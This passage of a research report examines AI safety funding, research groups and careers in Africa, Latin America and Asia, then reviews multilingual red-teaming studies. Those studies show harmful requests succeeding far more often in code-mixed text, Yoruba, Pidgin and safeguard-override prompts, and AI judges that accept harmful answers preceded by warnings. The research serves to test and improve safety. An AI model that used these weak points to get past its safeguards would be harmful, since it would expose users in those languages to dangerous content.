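The Global Center on AI Governance's *GCG Annual Report* (2026) makes both readings plausible. IDRC and the FCDO fund the Center's two flagship projects, including the Global Index on Responsible AI. Samuel Segun, who led the work on the African agenda for AI safety, is a senior researcher at the Center. The emphasis on rights, jobs and inequality in African papers may partly reflect these two donors' priorities. However, by the Center's account, researchers set the agenda before the African safety hub received its multi-year grant, although the grant came from donors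 who already supported them.

The Center's other backers include two companies with a stake in how African governments regulate them. In the same year it worked with Google on training for data protection regulators and a white paper on cloud policy, and with Meta on AI governance in Africa, the Middle East and Türkiye. A research centre with 13 staff can't easily refuse large partners, and they can influence which subjects it studies more easily than what it concludes. These partnerships aren't evidence that either company influenced the findings.

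Some catastrophic-risk funders have tried to widen their agendas. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has a Fairness Track focused on how AI could "empower the disempowered". Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who later measured the divide between safety and ethics research, as two of the track's evaluators that year. Recommended funding in the track reached $8.02 million in 2026, twice the top of the expected range.

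SFF opened a separate climate round of $2 million to $4 million. The round is open to work on AI's energy demand, though SFF wrote in its announcement that AI's effect on the environment is "currently tiny on a global scale". A study of emissions would fit the round better than a study of a Chilean aquifer.

### Which records show where money goes

No public source breaks down AI safety grants by country, but several have enough data for someone to work it out. The most complete is Manifund's *Trace* (2026), which by November 2026 covered $3.5 billion, more than 4,900 grants and over 800 funders. Anyone can download it. AI assigned most of its cause-area tags, which may be wrong, and some totals are guesses for funders that don't report.

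A count from Trace would also reflect the narrow definition of AI safety. Trace's listed sources include Coefficient, SFF and Schmidt Sciences, but not IDRC, the Gates Foundation or Ford. An African centre that relies on development grants could therefore appear to have almost no funding.

Open Philanthropy's older list gives each grant's organisation, subject, amount and date, but not its country. The entry for the Mexican fellowship names a person and leaves the organisation blank, so readers can identify the country only if they know that ITAM is in Mexico City. The AI Safety Fund, which the leading AI companies set up, names its grantees' institutions. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* includes the universities of Toronto and Illinois, and readers can look up the locations of the others.

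The Ford Foundation's database is the most helpful because it has a field for "benefiting locations". One entry, *Core support to Building Trust, Safety and Inclusion in Governance* (2025), records $3 million for the Institute of Public Finance Kenya and lists Africa, Kenya and worldwide as the locations. Crediting the full amount to each location would give a total of $9 million. The field also records who should benefit, so a grant to a British university for work on Kenya could also list Kenya.

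A good count would therefore record the grantee's address and the place under study separately, and note when a grantee passes money on. This would take a few weeks of tedious work. For Coefficient alone, it would mean looking up the recipients of the 232 grants behind the 2025 figure, which seems worth doing to replace an informal estimate with an actual count.

### Preference or a shortage of applicants

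The Alignment Project is a good test of whether funders' calls are open to the world, because it published figures for applicants as well as winners. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The winners came from eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

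So applicants in about 34 countries got nothing. That sounds damning, but only 7.5% of all applications succeeded. If a country sent two, and the assessors ignored location completely, its chance of getting nothing was:

(1 − 0.075)² = 86%

If a country sent 40 applications, the chance of all of them being rejected would be only 4%, and that result would need explaining. Neither announcement gives the number of applications from each country, so we can't tell which case applies. There may not be a second round to learn from soon, since UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely.

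Another reply is that few good proposals come from these regions. Coefficient reports "more promising projects than there are people to work on them" across the field, and Latin America has few senior safety researchers who could lead a $2 million project.

Other evidence suggests that many people apply when a call suits them. The Gates Foundation reported an "overwhelming response" to a call for researchers in low- and middle-income countries, and chose nearly 50 projects. In Cape Town, a fellowship on cooperation between AI systems had money for six fellows and room for up to nine more, according to Manifund's *Fund a fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*. Funding all nine would have cost $184,500, or $20,500 each. Neither case proves that the unfunded applicants were good, but the Cape Town organisers evidently thought they could fill the places.

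AI safety may have too few grantmakers. *We're building grantmaking.ai* argues that the field lacks people to assess proposals, especially small ones, and Coefficient says staff time is the main limit on its own work. In 2026, grantmaking.ai ran a $1 million round that received 581 applications. Reviewers endorsed 91 and the round funded 33, so at least 58 endorsed projects got no money from it. A grantmaker who is short of time has good reason to prefer one $20 million grant to a familiar laboratory over a hundred small grants to strangers. This would exclude most newcomers from Latin America even if funders had no bias against the region and it had many good applicants.

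Funders also have the principled reply that they choose topics by what is at stake. If advanced AI could kill everyone within a few years, a donor should fund the people most likely to prevent it, wherever they live, and people in Recife would benefit as much as anyone. It is hard to fault a donor who believes this for declining to fund research on hospital chatbots. But this argument only justifies a choice of topic, so it wouldn't explain why a Brazilian team working on catastrophic risk also failed to get money.

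Funders could find out which explanation is right by publishing, for each country, how many applications they received, shortlisted and funded, and how much money they awarded. Few applications with an ordinary success rate would suggest a shortage of applicants, or a call for proposals that discouraged people from applying. If there were many applications and a low success rate, the problem would more likely be the assessment, though weaker proposals could also be the cause. To distinguish between these two causes, a funder could have some reviewers score proposals with names, institutions and countries removed, and compare their scores with those of reviewers who saw the full proposals.

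Changing a call for proposals would be a stronger test. A funder could run the same programme twice, once limited to catastrophic risk and once open to any serious harm, and see whether the second call draws more applications from Africa and Latin America. It could also offer payment in advance, or accept proposals in Spanish and Portuguese. If applications rose sharply and scored as well as before, that would mean the old rules had been keeping good people out.

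None of this works for grants that funders find through their own research, because there are no applications to count. For those, Coefficient and the other funders would have to keep a list of the organisations they considered, where each was, and how they heard of it.

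## Research groups and careers outside the main centres

Someone in Buenos Aires or Cape Town who wants to work on AI safety can find a course and perhaps a fellowship a few months long, but will find it much harder to get a job in the field without moving abroad or working remotely for a foreign organisation. The local groups are young and depend mostly on foreign donors, and two of the best known in Latin America have already closed.

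| Group | Founded | Size | Funders include | Present state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub | 2024 | 250+ members, 16 volunteers | Coefficient Giving, BlueDot | Growing |
| Condor Camp, Brazil | about 2022 | 24 people at a 2024 camp | Open Philanthropy | Closed |
| AI Futures Fellowship, Mexico City | 2023 | – | Open Philanthropy | Closed |
| ILINA Program, Kenya | by 2024 | – | Donors on Manifund | Offered fellowships in 2025 |
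| AI Safety South Africa | – | 10 fellows in 2026 | Cooperative AI Foundation, Survival and Flourishing Fund | Active |
| African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security | 2025 | 20 planned student places | IDRC, FCDO | Second year of three |

Most of these details come from the groups' own websites and fundraising appeals, nearly all in English. A reading group that met for six months in Lima and then dissolved would probably leave no such record, so the surviving groups make the field look more stable than it is. But a Brazilian group that publishes only in Portuguese would also be easy to miss, so there may be more activity than these cases suggest.

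### Buenos Aires and two closures

The Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub (BAISH) is probably the largest AI safety group in Latin America. *Help the Argentinian AI Safety Community Grow*, the hub's appeal for donations on Manifund, reports twelve courses with more than 80 participants in total. Monthly events attract 50 to 80 people, about half of them newcomers.

Students who want to do research can apply for a six-month scholarship, AI Safety Argentina (AISAR). According to Good Ventures' *AI Safety Argentina* (2025), the scholarship connects them with established researchers at the University of Buenos Aires. Six scholars took part in late 2025, and the organisers planned to take 15 in the next round.

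The hub's members work on much the same problems as researchers in California. They have written about AI debate, in which models argue against each other to help a person judge a hard question, and about monitoring a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. BAISH's *Our Team* says its co-founder Eitan Sprejer, who trained as a physicist, has co-authored research accepted at NeurIPS workshops. Much of the group's other work began at weekend hackathons. Silva's count of safety papers covers only the main tracks of conferences, so it would exclude most of this work.

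The hub says it has helped five members, including some of its directors, into full-time AI safety jobs. That is a decent result for volunteers, but they are struggling to keep up with the work. Their grants don't allow them to pay salaries, so the directors used their own money to hire a part-time operations manager. They said the main limits on growth were a lack of senior people and a lack of time. A $27,000 grant from the grantmaking.ai round matches their budget for one and a half posts for six months.

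Condor Camp took Brazilian university students away for about a week to learn about existential risk. FGV's *Condor Camp* reports that the third camp, in Mexico City, had 17 places for Brazilians. Seven went to students from one school of applied mathematics in Rio.

The organisers reported on Manifund that 4% of alumni had AI safety positions and 23% had done some research in the field. The camps are small, so 4% is a handful of people at most. About 70% of alumni from the two latest camps answered a follow-up survey, and those who had lost interest were probably less likely to reply.

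In November 2024 Condor ran a camp in South Africa for 24 people, some of whom founded AI safety groups at the universities of the Witwatersrand and Stellenbosch. During the week, the number who saw a lack of knowledge as a barrier to joining the field fell from 15 to 8. The number worried about funding rose from 5 to 10, which seems reasonable given what they learned about how the field works.

*Announcing the ITAM AI Futures Fellowship* (AmAristizabal and Fernandez, 2023) invited students and early-career researchers from any country to spend eight weeks at ITAM in Mexico City in early 2024. Mentors could work remotely for a payment of $1,000. The two main organisers were Colombian. The fellowship brought research to Mexico City, but it could have done so with hardly any Mexican fellows.

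Both programmes have since closed. Condor had enough money early on. Open Philanthropy's *Condor Camp* (2023) records a grant of $301,197, and the 2024 record of the same name lists one of $652,465. Together these grants exceed the informal estimate of $800,000 for all of Coefficient's support in Latin America, so that estimate is too low. Including the Mexican and Argentine programmes, the total is at least $1.42 million, about 0.35% of the $409 million that Coefficient gave for AI safety and other catastrophic risks in 2025 alone.

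BAISH budgets $3,000 a month for a full-time post. At that rate, Condor's two grants could have paid five people for five years. An experienced researcher would cost more, and a camp can interest students who would never have applied for a job. But when a camp ends, its students need someone nearby with time to help them. There is still some activity in Mexico, where AI Safety México ran hackathon sites in Mérida and Guadalajara in 2026.

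### Different agendas in Africa

The ILINA Program in Kenya trains recent African graduates through a seminar followed by supervised research. Its coordinator, Cecil Abungu, was the lead author of the paper on why the Global South should care about highly capable AI. Manifund's *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship* describes a $12,000 stipend and help with conference travel.

The ILINA Program focuses on catastrophic risk. Its *2025 ILINA Junior Research Fellowship* suggests that fellows study how existing law could help prevent a catastrophe, how to stop advanced AI from contributing to biological attacks, and how to make governments in the Global South more concerned about existential risk. The last topic addresses a gap, since Iluobe and Selvan found that African governments rarely discuss losing control of AI. Research on biased hiring software would be hard to fit into this list.

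AI Safety South Africa, based in Cape Town, ran a three-month fellowship on cooperation between AI systems that ended in April 2026. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* says about one applicant in 100 got a place, which implies roughly 1,000 applicants for ten places. They came from eight countries, including South Africa, Sudan, India and Brazil. One fellow built a test of whether AI agents can tell when it is appropriate to share private information with each other.

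The African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security is also in Cape Town. It launched on 28 September 2025, according to the University of Cape Town's *UCT launches African Hub to lead AI safety and governance debates* (2025), and ITWeb describes a three-year plan. The university's AI Initiative leads the hub with the Global Center on AI Governance. According to IDRC, the hub is the twelfth AI laboratory in the AI4D network in sub-Saharan Africa and the first to specialise in policy and governance.

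AI4D says the Hub uses "AI safety" for technical work that makes systems reliable and "AI security" for defence against deliberate attacks. A major project now under way concerns the harms that AI causes to women and girls, which neither term usually covers. The Global Center on AI Governance describes meetings with community organisations to list and classify these harms, using what it calls a decolonial feminist approach.

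The two Cape Town groups share a city and a partner, the university's AI Initiative, so geography can't explain why one studies cooperation between AI agents and the other studies the abuse of women. Their funding could explain it, since donors concerned with advanced AI support the fellowship and two development agencies support the Hub. Each group may also have chosen its subject first and then found a funder who liked it.

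The difference may narrow, because the Hub plans to teach a technical AI safety course and red-teaming workshops, and the fellowship's organisers hoped their research would influence the Hub's. UCT AI Initiative's *About the Hub* lists places for 15 honours students (a one-year postgraduate degree in South Africa), four master's students and one doctoral student. A degree programme can keep producing researchers after a fellowship grant runs out, if the university pays the teachers. But the Hub has only one doctoral place, so most students who want to continue will have to look elsewhere.

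### Government and university groups in Asia

In India, the government and a public university play a larger role in the field than they do in Argentina or Kenya. The country's AI Safety Institute has been open since January 2025. The Centre for Communication Governance's *Exploring AISIs for the Global South* compares it with existing and planned institutes in ten other jurisdictions, including Kenya and Brazil, to identify lessons for new ones.

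India has 22 official languages, but most tests of AI models are in English. At a session in February 2026 reported by Digital Watch, Abhishek Singh of the government's India AI Mission said identifying the risks of AI was not enough without technical tools to deal with them. He said expertise was limited to a few institutions and named the Centre for Responsible AI at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras, which the computer scientist Balaraman Ravindran heads. India's institute will therefore depend partly on how many people such centres can train.

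Singapore already attracts researchers from elsewhere. It has an AI Safety Hub supported by Astralis, and HeySuccess' *The Singapore AI Safety Fellowship* advertised a residential programme from September to December 2026. The programme offered fellows 5,000 Singapore dollars a month and housing, and required a record of strong technical research. A programme like this means people don't have to move to London or California, but it could also draw the best young researchers away from Jakarta or Manila.

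### The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI

Five organisations launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI in New Delhi on 20 February 2026. They were Digital Futures Lab and the IIT Madras centre from India, the Global Center on AI Governance from South Africa, ITS Rio from Brazil, and the International Innovation Corps. The Global Center lists fifteen members, including a laboratory belonging to Cognizant, an American technology company, so not all of them are independent organisations from the South.

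Urvashi Aneja, who founded Digital Futures Lab, said that many countries in the Global South were unlikely to have their own safety institutes soon. Civil society groups could do some of that work because they are close to the clinics, schools and courts where people use AI, and can see problems that a laboratory test would miss. She announced five projects for the first year:

- tests of AI models in many languages, with the Collective Intelligence Project and Karya
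- a classification of harms to women, to support a database of incidents
- guidance for governments that buy AI systems
- better evaluation methods, with ITS Rio, starting with effects on jobs
- an evaluation of whether language models meet the needs of doctors and other health workers

The purchasing project could give the other projects some leverage over companies. Amir Banifatemi of Cognizant complained at the launch that companies face "no penalty" for being unsafe. A health ministry would impose a penalty if it refused to buy a chatbot until it passed a test in local languages. This would work better for India than for Malawi, whose orders are too small to matter to most companies.

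By May 2026 the network had made a submission to the UN's talks on AI governance. Digital Futures Lab's *Issue #32* (2026) summarises the network's requests, which include independent capacity to evaluate AI and explicit attention to environmental costs. The same newsletter announces a *Global South AI Safety Report*, co-chaired by Kalika Bali and Vukosi Marivate. The report will examine how people in the Global South build and use AI, what harms result, and where existing safety frameworks fall short. The network hopes to publish the first edition before the 2027 summit in Switzerland.

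This would give the network more control over the agenda than seats on someone else's panel. So far its announcements consist mostly of plans and advocacy, and the findings of the five projects will be a better test. Ravindran also warned at the launch that several AI safety networks were starting at once, including others in Africa and China. He wanted them to coordinate and to choose problems that need work across borders. Because there are so few experienced researchers, competing networks could easily invite the same people to more meetings.

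### Computing power, access and travel

Demand for the University of Cape Town's central computing cluster exceeds its capacity. The university's *UCT to lead Africa's first higher education dedicated AI compute initiative* (2026) describes a new cluster that should open by March 2027. The university expects about 100 active users in the first year and 300, from at least five institutions, by the end of the third. Researchers with unreliable internet will be able to submit a job and collect the results when their connection returns.

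Three hundred users is a small number for a continent, although the new cluster is meant to be the largest of its kind at an African university. The figures don't show how much safety research a lack of computing prevents, because some kinds of research need far less of it than others. Training a large model or studying its internal workings requires many chips, while attacking a commercial chatbot in Swahili requires a laptop and a modest budget. The university has also planned a study of how African researchers use the cluster and what keeps others out, which should provide better evidence.

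Most evidence on access to models is testimony. At an African round table reported by Digital Watch, Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, said that the continent's scientists needed access to models for evaluation and safety research. Researchers can already do much of this work with open models, but they can't inspect how a company's best model works if they can use it only through a public chatbot. Independent researchers in rich countries have the same problem, but those in Nairobi are probably less able to solve it because they are less likely to know anyone at the company.

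Organisers also plan around visas and airfares. In its appeal on Manifund, the Cape Town fellowship presented the city as an option for researchers who face restrictive visa rules elsewhere. ILINA asked donors for travel money, and BAISH supported some of a group of 16 Argentines who went to a conference in London in May 2026. These examples show that travel is a cost, but they do not show how often a refused visa ends a collaboration. Conferences could help measure this by asking absent authors why they did not attend.

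### Supervision and emigration

The shortage of senior supervisors is the best documented of these barriers. The Cooperative AI Foundation names eight mentors for the Cape Town fellowship, and all of them work outside Africa, seven for institutions in Europe or North America and one in Singapore. Remote supervision can work well, but the mentors choose which projects to supervise, and they will not be in Cape Town to advise later students.

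Manifund's *AI Safety East Africa* describes a group that trained people faster than it could support them. The group taught 40 learners from six countries, and 22 finished. Several had promising project ideas, but the volunteers who ran the course lacked the time and money to develop them.

A 2026 hackathon is a rough test of how much mentors matter. Apart Research, a nonprofit that runs AI safety competitions, held it at 17 sites in Latin America, Africa and Asia-Pacific. Teams had 48 hours to write a short research report. As far as its organiser knew, the Bogotá site was the only one with expert mentors available all weekend. Six of its eleven projects (55%) scored in the top fifth of all 216 entries, compared with 24 of the 118 projects (20%) from the other sites.

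Good mentoring may explain that difference, but the participants may also have been unusually strong, since 179 people applied to a site that hosted 33. The numbers are also small. Still, most of the people in Bogotá had never done AI safety research before, and the site cost only about $104 per participant. The organiser worked unpaid around a full-time job and thought the main constraint was time, rather than talent or money, though a salary from a funder could have freed up that time.

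Emigration worsens the shortage of supervisors, because the people most likely to become supervisors are also the most likely to get jobs abroad. Latin Americans already work on AI safety and governance at Cambridge, OpenAI and several think tanks in the Global North. Some emigrants still help. A Colombian researcher at OpenAI gave the closing talk in Bogotá, and others mentored the teams online from Europe.

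Researchers who work for a foreign employer have not necessarily emigrated. BAISH counts any full-time safety job as a success, whether in Argentina or abroad, and some of the organisations that hired its members may let them work from Buenos Aires. A group that wants to know whether it is building a local field should record where its former students live and whether they teach anyone there.

### Joining, building or adapting

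Latin Americans in AI safety can join institutions in the North, build separate ones at home, or adapt Northern methods to local problems. Researchers in Africa and Asia could use the same broad strategies.

Joining an established research centre abroad is the quickest way into the field. A Brazilian who moves to London gets experienced colleagues, computing power and a salary without waiting for a laboratory to open in São Paulo. Some Latin Americans in the field argue that most people can do the most good in the main centres, because the important decisions about AI are made in the United States, China and Europe. This argument is strong if the aim is to prevent a global catastrophe. But the next student in São Paulo has one fewer person to learn from, and the emigrant will usually work on a question that someone in London chose.

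Building separate institutions gives local people more control, but it costs much more and takes longer. LatamGPT, coordinated by a Chilean research centre, is Latin America's clearest example, but its public materials contain little about safety testing. Owning a model makes its risks easier to study but does not guarantee that anyone will study them.

A research laboratory would be cheaper to build. Latin America has good university groups in machine learning, but none is known for a permanent programme on the technical problems that leading safety laboratories study. BAISH lists FAIR, at the University of Buenos Aires, as a sister organisation that works on alignment and the evaluation of AI systems. FAIR could become the first group known for such a programme if it had secure academic posts.

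Research groups that don't rely on foreign models can still depend on foreign money. Nigatu (2026), in *An Introspective Look at the African AI Landscape*, reports on a workshop at Deep Learning Indaba, an African machine learning conference. Some participants wanted African businesses to replace Western funders. They disagreed about whether to seek private investment and grow quickly, or to grow slowly with communities in charge. Several pointed to China and India as examples of rapid progress, while panellists warned about the harm to people and the environment there.

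Brazilian modernist artists of the 1920s used the term *antropofagia*, or cultural cannibalism, for consuming foreign culture and making something Brazilian from it. A team at the Federal University of Goiás did something similar with Northern methods in MiJaBench, which uses red-teaming to test models in Portuguese and English. This kind of work is fairly cheap, and local researchers have an advantage in it. Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example at the network's launch. In some local languages, the phrase for a pregnant woman's waters breaking translates literally as "thrown away water", which an AI system might not recognise as an emergency but a native speaker would know to test.

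Researchers in the Global South risk becoming translators of other people's tests. A team that adapts a test also inherits its assumptions about which harms matter. Nigatu makes a related criticism of data collection, calling it "borderline theatrical" to add African languages while leaving African communities out of the decisions.

Researchers who adapt AI safety work to their region can change its questions as well as its language. Some safety researchers worry about gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence over the economy and the state as AI makes their participation unnecessary. Latin Americans have long had similar worries about depending on foreign technology and capital. A researcher in Bogotá could study how a government loses the ability to run a public service after handing it to a foreign AI system. This would interest people concerned with catastrophic risk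 as well as those concerned with present harm.

These strategies can also support each other. Someone could train in London, return to Buenos Aires and supervise five students who adapt what she learned. But she needs a job to return to, so a few permanent senior posts would probably help these groups more than another round of introductory courses.

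## Tests and audits in other languages and regions

Researchers who gave AI models the same requests in several languages found that the models often handle harmful requests worse in other languages than in English. Researchers have also audited systems that governments and hospitals use to score people, and found serious faults in some that their operators had missed. Both kinds of evidence suggest that a narrow research base misses real faults, but the evidence that only local researchers can find them is much weaker.

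### The same requests in different languages

To compare a model's safety across languages, researchers translate a set of harmful requests, give every version to the model, and count how often it refuses or produces something harmful. The comparison is fair only if the translations keep the meaning and whoever judges the answers is equally strict in each language.

*Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee, 2026) brings together four studies, all with Banerjee as first author. The widest safety gap was between English and text that mixes languages within a sentence, as many people in India write every day. In *Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations* (2025), harmful requests succeeded about 9% of the time in English and about 69% in mixed text, with rates above 90% in some Hindi and Arabic cases. The same weakness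 appeared in mixed text that ordinary users had written. The paper also presents a correction that recovered about 80% of the lost safety. If that means 80% of the 60-point increase, about 21% of the requests would still have succeeded, more than twice the English rate.

Another of the four studies tested models with 3,150 harmful or borderline requests across ten languages. Open models did worse in low-resource languages (those with little digital text for training), such as Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. Adjusting about 3% of a model's parameters, the numbers it learns in training, improved safety in all ten languages. A third study found that when researchers corrected a fact in English, the correction often did not carry over to Hindi, Tamil or Kannada. A company that fixes dangerous medical advice in English could therefore leave it in place for Tamil speakers.

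The international network of AI safety institutes found a smaller gap. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how institutes from Singapore, Kenya, Japan and elsewhere tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources dates the exercise to early 2025 in *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The full set had 699 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, other crime and attempts to override a model's safeguards. People who knew each language judged whether the answers were safe and relevant.

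On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. The models did slightly worse in most languages than in English, but every language was within about 10 to 15 percentage points of it. They did much worse when prompts tried to override their safeguards, and at least one of them gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Swahili. On privacy, however, English scored about 8 points below the best other language for one model and 14 points below for the other.

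The institutes found a gap of 10 to 15 points, while Banerjee and colleagues found one of 60. These results are compatible because the two teams used different requests and models, and the institutes didn't set out to test mixed text. But neither figure is a good general estimate of the gap between English and other languages. To learn how safe a model is in Nairobi, a funder needs a test that reflects how people there write, often mixing Swahili with English.

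The institutes also checked whether a third AI model could replace the human judges. It disagreed with them on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu, an Indian language, but on 5% or less in four of the ten languages. The most common disagreements were over answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful content anyway, which the AI judge accepted because of the warning. Many larger benchmarks rely on AI judges, so a difference of a few points between languages in their scores may come from the judge.

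Vij and colleagues describe their results as indicative because they ran most tests once and had few human judges per language. The exercise was one of a series run by the network. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes the trial run that began the series. The third exercise tested AI agents on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*.

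### When a model doesn't understand the request

A model can seem safe in a language because it barely understands that language. Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues measured this directly in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026). The team, led from the African Institute for Mathematical Sciences in Cameroon, wrote or adapted 400 harmful requests in English, 228 of them new and about Nigeria. They translated these into Nigerian Pidgin and Yoruba, which about 42 million people speak. Two native speakers per language then scored a sample of 120 answers from each of six models.

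| Model | Harmful answers, English | Harmful answers, Yoruba | Harmful answers, Pidgin | Yoruba requests understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 101 | 60% | 25% | 48% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34% | 11% | 46% | 8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 18% | 41% | 23% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16% | 31% | 31% | 31% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13% | 6% | 12% | 92% |
| Qwen3 32B | 13% | 1% | 28% | 8% |

Only two of the six models gave more harmful answers in Yoruba than in English. Qwen3, which looks safest, understood only 8% of the Yoruba requests, and Llama 3.1 sometimes just repeated the request back. By contrast, GPT-4o mini understood most of the Yoruba requests but refused only 1% of them, compared with 47% in English. Its rate of harmful answers more than doubled, rising by 23 points. With 120 answers per language, a rise that large is very unlikely to be chance.

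Pidgin shares much of its vocabulary with English, so most models understood it better than Yoruba, but four of the six gave more harmful answers in Pidgin than in English. A model could therefore become more dangerous as it learns a language, if its safety training doesn't keep up. In Pidgin, requests for stereotypes about Nigerian ethnic, religious and other groups succeeded most often, at 44%.

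The judges seem to have scored understanding inconsistently. GPT-4o mini scored only 50% for understanding in English, lower than in Yoruba, probably because the judges counted many of its refusals as failures to understand. It had refused 47% of the English requests. They don't seem to have done this with Gemini, which refused 69% of the English requests but still scored 98% for understanding. Comparisons of these scores between English and Yoruba are therefore unreliable for some models, but this doesn't affect the main finding about GPT-4o mini, which is based on refusals and harmful answers.

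Gemini had low rates of harm in all three languages and understood nearly everything, so poor safety in Yoruba isn't inevitable. But including a language in the training data isn't enough to make a model safe in that language. Aya 101's training data included Yoruba and 100 other languages, yet the model understood little Yoruba.

The same problem can affect tests of bias. *Safety Alignment Illusion* (2026) found that open models showed less stereotyping in Hinglish, a mix of Hindi and English, than in single languages. The paper suggests that a lack of Hinglish training data may explain this, which would mean the low score reflects ignorance rather than fairness.

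Refusing safe requests is also a failure, because it denies people ordinary help. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) compares two older open models in English and eleven other languages. One refused 94% of a set of harmful requests in English but only 74% in Turkish. The other refused harmful requests about equally often in every language, but wrongly refused 6.4% of safe requests in English and between 13.0% and 23.7% in the other languages. A single safety score would not distinguish these faults, and fixing one could easily make the other worse.

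Companies can also use models to detect harmful text, but this too works poorly in mixed languages. *Indi-RomCoM* (2026) tests models on instructions that combine English with Indian languages written in the Latin alphabet. Most models scored below 50% at recognising toxic text.

### Which groups a model protects

Safeguards can also differ between groups of people within one language. Brito, Rios and colleagues (2026) measured this with the Brazilian benchmark MiJaBench in *Safety Is Not Universal*. They gave 14 models 43,961 requests in English and Portuguese for hateful content about 16 minority groups, and recorded the defence rate, the share of requests that did not produce the hateful content.

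| Group | English: difference from average defence rate | Portuguese: difference from average defence rate |
|---|---|---|
| Black people | +12.3 points | +4.9 points |
| LGBTQIA+ people | +6.5 | +3.1 |
| Muslims | +4.9 | +2.1 |
| Jewish people | +1.2 | +4.4 |
| Native peoples | −2.1 | −1.1 |
| Women | −3.4 | +0.5 |
| Disabled people | −8.1 | −4.1 |

The groups rank similarly in both languages, but the gap between the best- and worst-protected is 20 points in English and 9 in Portuguese. The smaller gap doesn't mean that models are safer in Portuguese, because the figures are differences from each language's own average, and a model that refused nothing would treat every group equally. The smallest Qwen model came close to refusing nothing, with a defence rate of 2%. A much larger Qwen model had a rate of 16% overall, but 31% for Black people and 7% to 8% for people with disabilities.

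Brito and colleagues suspect that models have learned which groups feature most in American public debate. This would explain why models protected Mexicans much better than Chinese people, although both are common targets of xenophobia. This is plausible, but they didn't examine the models' training data.

Local knowledge shapes the choice of test material. Brito and colleagues used separate collections of hate speech in English and Portuguese because translation can remove the insult. For instance, a remark about watermelons can be a racial slur in American English but is only about fruit in Portuguese. But the two sets of requests differ in more than language, so comparisons between them are approximate.

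They also showed that further training can reduce the problem. After training only on attacks against other groups, a small Llama model's defence rate for Native Americans rose from 32% to 73%. They didn't test harmless requests, so some of the improvement could come from the model refusing more requests of all kinds.

### Whether the gap has narrowed

For widely used languages, results from 2026 suggest that the gap is now small in many models. Naphade and colleagues (2026), in *AIR-BENCH Live*, gave 14 models 2,680 harmful requests, a quarter each in English, Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese. A refusal scored 1, a partial answer 0.5 and full compliance 0. They published each model's score for English and for all four languages together, which understates the gap because the second score includes English. The score for the other three languages is:

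Other languages = (4 × all languages − English) / 3

Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest drop, from 0.65 in English to an average of 0.49 outside English, a difference of 0.16. The 0.49 is calculated as (4 × 0.53 − 0.65) / 3. The average drop was about 0.04 for the 12 models whose own behaviour the test measured, and three of them did slightly better outside English.

The other two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, had perfect scores in every language because their companies' filters blocked all the requests before they reached the models. This protects users in Brazil, Japan and the United States alike. But a filter that blocks everything in a benchmark of harmful requests might also block many harmless ones, which this test couldn't detect.

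*Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (October 2026) reports that GPT-5.4-mini refused between 97.4% and 99.5% of harmful requests across nine language arrangements, some of them involving Spanish or Chinese. *HealMed* (2026) compares how often models refused to answer health questions in nine languages. The older GPT-4o refused 2% in Zulu, 1.5% in Swahili, and none in English, German or Spanish. Across all nine languages, GPT-5.4 refused only 0.06% and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. This improves access to health information, though the answers are useful only if they are correct.

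Nobody has shown the same improvement for harmful requests in languages such as Yoruba. Anyanwu and colleagues published in October 2026, but the newest models they tested date from 2025. None of these studies covers the latest models from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. Researchers could settle much of this by giving current models the requests that Anyanwu and colleagues used and having native speakers judge the responses. The team plans to release the requests, so the test should not cost much.

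Companies could also publish their own results by language, as Bhatia and colleagues want them to under the New Delhi commitments. Anthropic acknowledges in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 that the quality of the model's output varies by language. For the earlier Claude Opus 4.1, the company ran a shortened set of safety tests in English only, according to the *Claude 4.1 System Card*.

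### Audits of systems in use

Multilingual tests examine models, but the way a hospital or ministry uses a model also affects people. An algorithmic audit examines a deployed AI system for errors and harms. A second-party audit is one that a client of the system's maker commissions, while a third-party audit is independent.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, counted fewer than twenty published audits and assessments of deployed systems over a decade in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia, or about ten to fifteen by the strictest definition. They found no fully published audit in sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean. Latin American governments alone have at least 234 documented algorithms.

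Galdon Clavell and Magaard missed at least one audit. *Algorithmic Behaviors Across Regions* (2024) audits YouTube search results for COVID-19 misinformation in the United States and South Africa, and it cites several other audits in the Global South, mostly of Google Search. Galdon Clavell and Magaard include audits of commercial face-recognition services in India, so they can't have left out the search audits simply because the systems were commercial. The true count is probably higher than theirs, but it would have to be many times higher for audits to cover a large share of the systems in use.

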